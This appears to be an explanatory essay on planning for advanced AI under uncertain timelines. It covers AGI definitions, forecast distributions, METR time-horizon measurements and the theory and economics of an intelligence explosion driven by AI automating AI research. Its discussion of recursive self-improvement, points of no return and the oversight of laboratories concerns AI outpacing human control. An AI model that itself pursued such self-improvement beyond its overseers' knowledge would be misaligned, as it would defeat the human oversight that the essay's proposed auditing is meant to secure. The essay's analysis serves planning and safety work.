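# Planning for advanced AI under uncertainty: forecasts of its trajectory and judgements from current systems

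## The planning question and its terms

Planning for advanced AI means choosing laws, institutions and technical safeguards for AI systems that do not exist yet. Several companies are trying to build AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Nobody knows when they will succeed, and informed forecasts run from next year to well into the next century. Some protective measures take years to put in place, so governments, laboratories and researchers have to make some choices before anyone knows the date.

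Suppose an official must decide today whether to fund a national laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Secure buildings, specialised staff and legal powers of access will take three years to put in place. If human-level AI is two years off, the laboratory will open a year late, and the money would have done more good in cruder measures that could start at once. If human-level AI is twenty years off, the laboratory will be seventeen years old when it matters most, and its design will rest on guesses about threats from systems quite unlike the ones that arrive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations. Officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they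 wait for conclusive evidence.

The official can reason from the trajectory of AI, using trends, models and theory of AI progress to estimate what systems will be able to do when the laboratory opens, and build for that. This lets her prepare for a danger before it exists, though it may never exist. Or she can reason from present systems, building for what existing AI demonstrably does and revising the design as new systems appear. This approach relies on evidence that people can check, but its protections lag behind AI development by however long they take to build.

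Hardly anyone relies on only one of these approaches. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, urges his readers to stop being theorists and become empiricists, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks than influential forecasts imply. Yet he also uses those data to argue about how fast AI will improve, which is a claim about its trajectory. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates as observations come in, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a plan to do so every quarter. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted and its human authors checked, want planners to use forecasts as scenarios and tie them to observable triggers. For example, planners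 should revise any assumption that rests on a distant date if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Bengio and colleagues also mix the two, setting an inventory of what AI can do now beside four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If progress stalls, AI in 2030 quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of human support. If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant that can remember, browse the web and correct its own errors on longer jobs. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and lags mainly at physical ones. The OECD's analysts consider all four plausible,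 and there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. The official's laboratory would need different staff and tests in each scenario.

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Definitions share this core but can differ widely. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI*, the evaluation organisation METR defines it as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. METR also lists economic definitions, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. A single firm could in principle reach the profit figure with a very popular product that fell well short of human ability.

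Forecast dates for advanced AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two targets that sound nearly alike. A date for AGI is therefore of little use to a planner unless the forecaster says what they mean by AGI.

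Transformative AI is AI whose effects change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The term is defined by these effects, whatever kind of system causes them. A system with large gaps in its abilities might therefore qualify if it were good at research, while an AGI that its makers never put to use might not. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), compared his definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous, since none specifies what would count as "comparable" or "radical" change.

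Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters often use a slightly lower milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all such tasks.

None of these thresholds is sharp. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares them to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can usefully plan for the cloud, for instance by bringing rope, even though once they are in the haze they may disagree about whether they have entered it yet. Ord thinks AI has reached the haze, because he finds it debatable whether existing frontier systems already count as AGI. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that they do, but he disagrees.

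Some dangers may arise before AI reaches any of the milestones. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers did not need to decide whether those models were AGI. For the official's laboratory, the relevant date may be when AI gains one specific ability, years before it reaches general competence.

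### Capability, deployment and the transformation of society

Talk of AGI "arriving" also conflates events that may be far apart in time. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Technical capability begins when a system first has the ability in question, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment begins when organisations build that ability into widely used products and routines. Societal transformation begins when the ability has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

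Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can disagree by decades about when it will transform society, because they disagree about how quickly organisations change. A historian of technology might reason from electricity. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before the productivity gains showed across the sector, and a similar lag would put the transformation between 2050 and 2070. A software investor might expect it by 2033, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, companies can distribute software almost instantly, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. Similarly, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

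Evidence on the lag so far gives some support to each of them. Bengio and colleagues note that AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. In medicine, AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. The lag may vary from trade to trade, with no single figure for the whole economy.

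The stage a planner should watch depends on what she is planning. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it. They would let labour and education policy follow economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Slow adoption therefore gives a testing laboratory no extra time, though it might give a retraining programme a good deal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds another deadline, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. This point does not fit neatly into any of the three stages and, if it exists, could pass while economic statistics still look ordinary.

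### Doubling time

Many forecasts of capability assume exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at L and doubles every d months equals L × 2^(t/d) after t months.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time at well-specified software tasks that take a human expert half an hour, and that the length of such tasks had doubled roughly every seven months over six years. If that continued, AI would manage one-hour tasks after seven months, eight-hour tasks after twenty-eight and sixteen-hour tasks after thirty-five. By the time the official's laboratory opened, the systems it tested would handle tasks about thirty times as long as the ones AI could handle when she signed the order. Slightly more than half of that gain would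 come in the last seven months, so someone who judged by present systems could watch for more than two years and see nothing very alarming.

The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If it is four months instead of seven, there are nine doublings in three years, and half an hour becomes 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. People who disagree by a few months about the doubling time can therefore disagree about whether an AI will be able to do two days' work unaided or a substantial project.

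The trend may not continue. The OECD illustrates its scenarios with historical cases. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots, while computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades. A planner who extrapolated from aircraft speeds in 1955 would have made the wrong forecast. The tasks also give reason for caution, because they are tidier than ordinary work and many employers could not accept a failure rate of one in five.

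### How to read a timeline

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, so the forecaster allows a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside it.

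In forecasts of AI milestones, the median date is typically later than the mode. A future milestone cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could arrive decades after the most likely date, so the probability curve typically rises to an early peak and then declines in a long tail to the right.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's early-2026 probability distribution for the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some date after 2050. Summarising this forecast as "2028" would name a year by which he thought the milestone unlikely to have arrived. Summarising it as "four years", based on the median, would omit the one-in-ten chance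 he gave to a wait of more than a quarter of a century.

The official can use the whole of Kokotajlo's curve, which Ord divides by American presidential terms. He gets 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the official had started work at the beginning of 2026 on her laboratory, which takes three years to open, Kokotajlo's numbers would have implied a chance of about 28% that it opened too late. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away, which puts the same risk at about 10%. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts use different milestones. Although their medians are eight years apart, both give the laboratory a good chance of opening in time and some risk of opening too late.

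Confusing the mode with the median has already led to false news reports. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian* and other papers compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with a new model's figure that was closer to a median, and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but that is a smaller change than a comparison with 2027 suggests.

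He has since moved his dates earlier again. In April 2026 he brought forward his median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

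### The evidence a planner has

Planners can draw on five kinds of evidence. Theorists ask whether AI that helps to build better AI could set off ever faster progress. They can describe unprecedented events, so nobody can yet check their claims against a real case. Analysts of trends measure quantities such as computing power or the length of tasks and extrapolate from them, which works only while the trend holds. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect the judgements of people who weigh all of this evidence, and the record of earlier predictions gives some idea of how far to trust them. Experiments and field studies show what people get done with current AI, often in messier conditions than a benchmark allows. Observers inside the laboratories may be the first to see whether AI is speeding up AI research, though they depend on the companies for access. Most of the forecasting methods that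 Sarma and colleagues review predict technical capability, and far fewer predict deployment or the transformation of society, so a planner whose measure depends on those later stages has less evidence to use.

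## The theory of a singularity and an intelligence explosion

People use the word "singularity" for three ideas that are easy to confuse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses it for steadily accelerating technology, in which each generation of tools helps to build the next and every decade brings more change than the one before. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term in 1983 and returned to it in an influential 1993 article, used it for the point when minds greater than human ones start to shape events, because people living before that point cannot predict what happens after it. The third idea is the "intelligence explosion" that the British statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which a machine that is better than people at designing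 machines builds a better one, which builds a better one still.

These ideas have different consequences for the official planning her testing laboratory. If Kurzweil is right, she can plan by extending a curve. If Vinge is right, she can plan only up to a certain date, and anything beyond it is guesswork. Good's mechanism depends on conditions that she can try to check. Evidence for one idea is not necessarily evidence for another, since technology could accelerate for a century without any machine designing its successor. The philosopher David Chalmers takes Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity", as do most theorists who have tried to work out when one would follow.

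### Good's argument

Good had been a statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. His article opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", and much of it is about how to build one, using a theory of how the brain stores meaning. The argument for an explosion takes up a few lines. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good adds that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

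Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but improvement could still stop if the design problem gets harder faster than the designers get better. Good assumed it would continue when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and much of the later debate is about whether that assumption can be justified.

### Chalmers's premises

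Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are then:

1. There will be AI before long.
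2. Once there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. Once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that it holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines would be a defeater.

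Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. One could object that the brain relies on processes no artificial system could copy, but Chalmers sees little evidence for that.

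Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. If they can easily improve the method, better versions will follow. Brain simulation is a doubtful candidate, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a cleverer brain. Machine learning is a much better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks easier to defend than it did in 2010.

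Chalmers supports premise 3 with an induction. Suppose people build the first AI+, and it is more intelligent than they are by some margin, δ. If it can build a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and each new system can do the same, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, or AI++. The series need not continue forever. For example, a hundred steps are enough if a hundred increases of δ add up to AI++.

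This induction works only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers the possibility that a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one only 5% more intelligent than itself, which in turn can manage only a 2.5% improvement, and so on. However many successors followed, none would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. Chalmers replies that small differences in intelligence among people seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing, for example, helped to design the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. This is thin support because it compares people at one moment, when the idea of a computer was there to be found. It doesn't show whether the fiftieth improvement would be as easy to find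 as the first, which a planner would want to know.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is motivation, because people or their machines may choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they doubted that the American government would try to prevent such research, since a foreign power might then succeed first.

### The growth equation

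Economists have a way to state the proportionality thesis in measurable terms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever researchers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing power. By one measure, it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A increases over time, t. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. λ is lower if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, each further 1% improvement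 is as easy as the last, and the larger β is, the faster the difficulty rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

If AI does the research, then in the simplest case the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, because more efficient algorithms yield more or better AI workers from the same chips. Replacing L with A turns the growth rate into A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as more capable AI raises the research input, and slows down as the easy ideas run out. Overall, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if β is larger. Researchers often express this comparison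 as the ratio λ/β, called the return to research, or r. In steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The equation also implies that each doubling of A takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, and the time this takes depends heavily on the multiple:

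| Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 4.8 months | 0.8 months | 27 months |
| as long as the last | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 7.2 months | 31 months | 156 months |

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, even an infinite series of doublings takes only 30 months (6 ÷ 0.2). The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a steeper version in 1996, in which AI designers double the speed of their own hardware after two years, then after one year, then after six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nothing physical can double infinitely often, so the equation must have stopped describing the world by the end of that period, when some limit on energy, chips or ideas will have taken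 over. The equation doesn't show how much more capable AI will have become before it meets that limit.

The official's laboratory takes 36 months to build. At 0.8, the thousandfold improvement is complete just over nine months before the laboratory opens. At 1.0, capability has doubled six times by the opening, and at 1.2, a little over four times. Yet the first two doublings take 10.8 months in the fast case and 13.2 in the slow one. With noisy measurements, she could easily fail to tell the two cases apart in the first year, when the information would help her most.

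### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported. He points out that good ideas tend to get harder to find, and that a process that accelerates at first can slow down long before it reaches superintelligence. He also doubts that growth in computing power produces comparable growth in intelligence.

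Growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns to research. The equation represents these as β, and growth can still accelerate if λ is larger. In other industries, firms have offset the rising difficulty of research by hiring more researchers, but they eventually run out of people to hire. An AI developer with automated researchers can copy them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find two further ways in which automation can offset diminishing returns. Progress in one field of research can raise productivity in others, and higher economic output can pay for more research.

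Thorstad's doubt about computing power is harder to assess because the answer depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear growth in the ratings of chess programs, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence that explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure that does not. The argument for an intelligence explosion is interesting only if the measure tracks something people care about.

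Thorstad seems to me right about the burden of proof, though.

 

An intelligence explosion requires λ to stay above β through many doublings, and a few years of rapid progress in one young field is not enough to establish that it will.

### Compute and experiments

The equation also treats labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers need many chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI put only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work that never reached a product. If a developer multiplies its AI researchers by a hundred and keeps the same chips, most of them may end up waiting for chips to become free. How far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

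The gains from better algorithms may also depend on computing power. Some research suggests that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly when developers trained very large models. In an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer buys more chips, so capability stalls at T². But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger ones. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

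AI could also help relieve the shortage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chip designs or helps manufacture more chips. The hardware loops could continue after software reached a limit, but they would probably give a planner more warning because factories take time to build.

Even within software, AI may speed up only some of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's computing needs to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements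 cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from paying people did. The agents' curve came from a single run, so it is suggestive at best.

Much AI research is done on computers, where a result may arrive in hours, but physical work such as running a drug trial or building a factory takes years, however clever its designers are. An explosion in AI research could therefore be well under way while medicine and manufacturing still moved at close to their usual speed.

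### The trouble with "intelligence"

Some critics object that "intelligence" is too vague for the argument to work. After hearing Chalmers present it, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 article does define them, but in terms of how "intelligent" a system is, which will not satisfy anyone who doubts that intelligence is a single thing.

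Chalmers has a better reply, which makes the argument without the word "intelligence" or any general measure of it. If systems that are better at a specific ability G, such as programming, can build systems that are better still, then G explodes. If enough growth in G always brings some growth in another ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, then H explodes too. This version depends on the two abilities being connected, and Chalmers considers the strength of such connections an open question.

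Cunningham and colleagues, working from economics, draw nearly the same distinction. They separate the "narrow" ability to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that produce economic value. AI research can accelerate through feedback in the narrow ability alone. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, concentrated in mathematics, software and other work where a computer can check the answer. The official's tests on economically useful tasks could therefore miss the early stages of an explosion. An explosion in AI research might also affect the wider world less than Good supposed.

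### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or chips from outside. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research, r, equal to 1. At that value, progress can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, which means roughly 15% more research for each point.

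Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score increases engineers' productivity by about 9%, which is one doubling every 8 points. The loop needs one every 4.5 points. The estimate compares two Anthropic models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, or two doublings. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor when chips are also scarce. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be strengthening.

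The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. Using that figure, with the other inputs unchanged, raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the engineers' fourfold gain would be enough to exceed it. If the true gain is only twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop falls short of the threshold under either estimate of algorithmic progress. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

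Two weeks later, GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper by researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They warn that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They argue that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because developers can copy AI systems. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

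Dong Jing's *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* reports that the paper cites studies of three areas of AI research, whose central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. In the paper's central calculation, if AI fully automated the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks. InfoCom's *Researchers Seek State Control Before a Possible "Intelligence Explosion"* (2026) reports that the paper also names factors that could slow or prevent this, including limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating all the work, and diminishing returns.

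The two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what happens while people still do much of the research, and Hinton and his co-authors ask what happens after AI has taken it over. Both could be right if the feedback is too weak now but becomes strong enough as automation approaches completion. They do differ over r, and the difference matters because at 1.9 the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would already be just enough. Both papers also apply returns measured on human research to research by AI, which may run out of easy improvements sooner, as it did with NanoGPT.

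### Conditions and warning signs

The official can use the theory to decide what to measure. Faster progress alone is weak evidence of an explosion, because companies have been adding staff and chips so quickly that progress might accelerate without help from AI. She would need to know whether each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the last, after allowing for those extra inputs. She would also want to know how much more research a developer completes after adopting a new model, and whether the tasks that still need people are shrinking or have become the bottleneck.

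Most of this information is inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend running AI systems for their own research, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Hinton and his co-authors want governments to place auditors inside the companies and require reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress and how research spending is divided. Without such numbers, people can interpret the same facts in opposite ways. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some participants saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was approaching, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

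The theory does not give a date for an intelligence explosion, so forecasters have to base one on other evidence. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to forecast a singularity by 2021. Kurzweil based his forecast of human-level AI by 2030 on estimates of when engineers could simulate a whole brain. Chalmers trusted neither method and would say only that human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100. The growth equation doesn't give a date either, because it counts time from when AI takes over the research, and forecasters such as AI Futures Project have to estimate that moment from measured trends.

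## Forecasts that extrapolate measured trends

Forecasters use METR's series of time horizons more than any other measured trend. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR published the first series in March 2025, and people have since used its chart to argue both for investing in AI and for slowing it down. Forecasters extend the chart's line to a task length that matters to them and read off the date. The hard part is deciding how far to trust the line and which task length to choose.

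### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, it rewrites a tool that simulates financial trades, aiming to make it thirty times as fast.

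The researchers then timed skilled people doing the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded. For 21 tasks that nobody had timed, they estimated the length themselves.

Next, they ran each AI model on each task about eight times and marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so for each model the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

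P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β widens the gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

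Finally, they plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the AI may need far less time. According to METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes overall success on tasks of a given length, and the chance of success can vary widely between those tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure would therefore help with some tasks but not others.

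Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap between them is wider, perhaps because some tasks are simply beyond the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

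The human times also need interpreting, because the people METR timed were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. A task that METR timed at two hours might therefore take an experienced insider 7 to 24 minutes.

Critics think the tasks are the bigger problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they are contrived, since a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other people, and most carry little penalty for mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of people small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of the objection about the tasks by rating the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about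 as fast on both. Witkin's objection to the tasks therefore counts more against the length of the horizons than against their rate of growth, though even the messiest tasks were less messy than most jobs.

### The series and its doubling times

The 50% horizon of leading models has grown from seconds to about a working week:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
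| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

These figures come from three versions of the test. The GPT-2 figure uses the original tasks. The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview use Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January 2026. The GPT-6 Astra figure uses a set with still longer tasks, which METR introduced in November.

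Forecasters quote different doubling times for this series because they fit the line to different periods. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 data give 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on a short period and a handful of models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. After studying the January data and some newer models, Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of 4 months, and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, settled on 4.5 months.

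Part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. The January set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper because GPT-4 is near its start and GPT-5 near its end. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, mostly because of the change in tasks.

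METR's task set also had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. If a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, METR can tell that its time horizon is long but has little idea how long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

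METR tried to get past that ceiling in its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents new evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. The update also includes more open-ended work, where the models did much worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work with a checkable answer, and a company cannot infer from it that AI could choose next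 month's research project.

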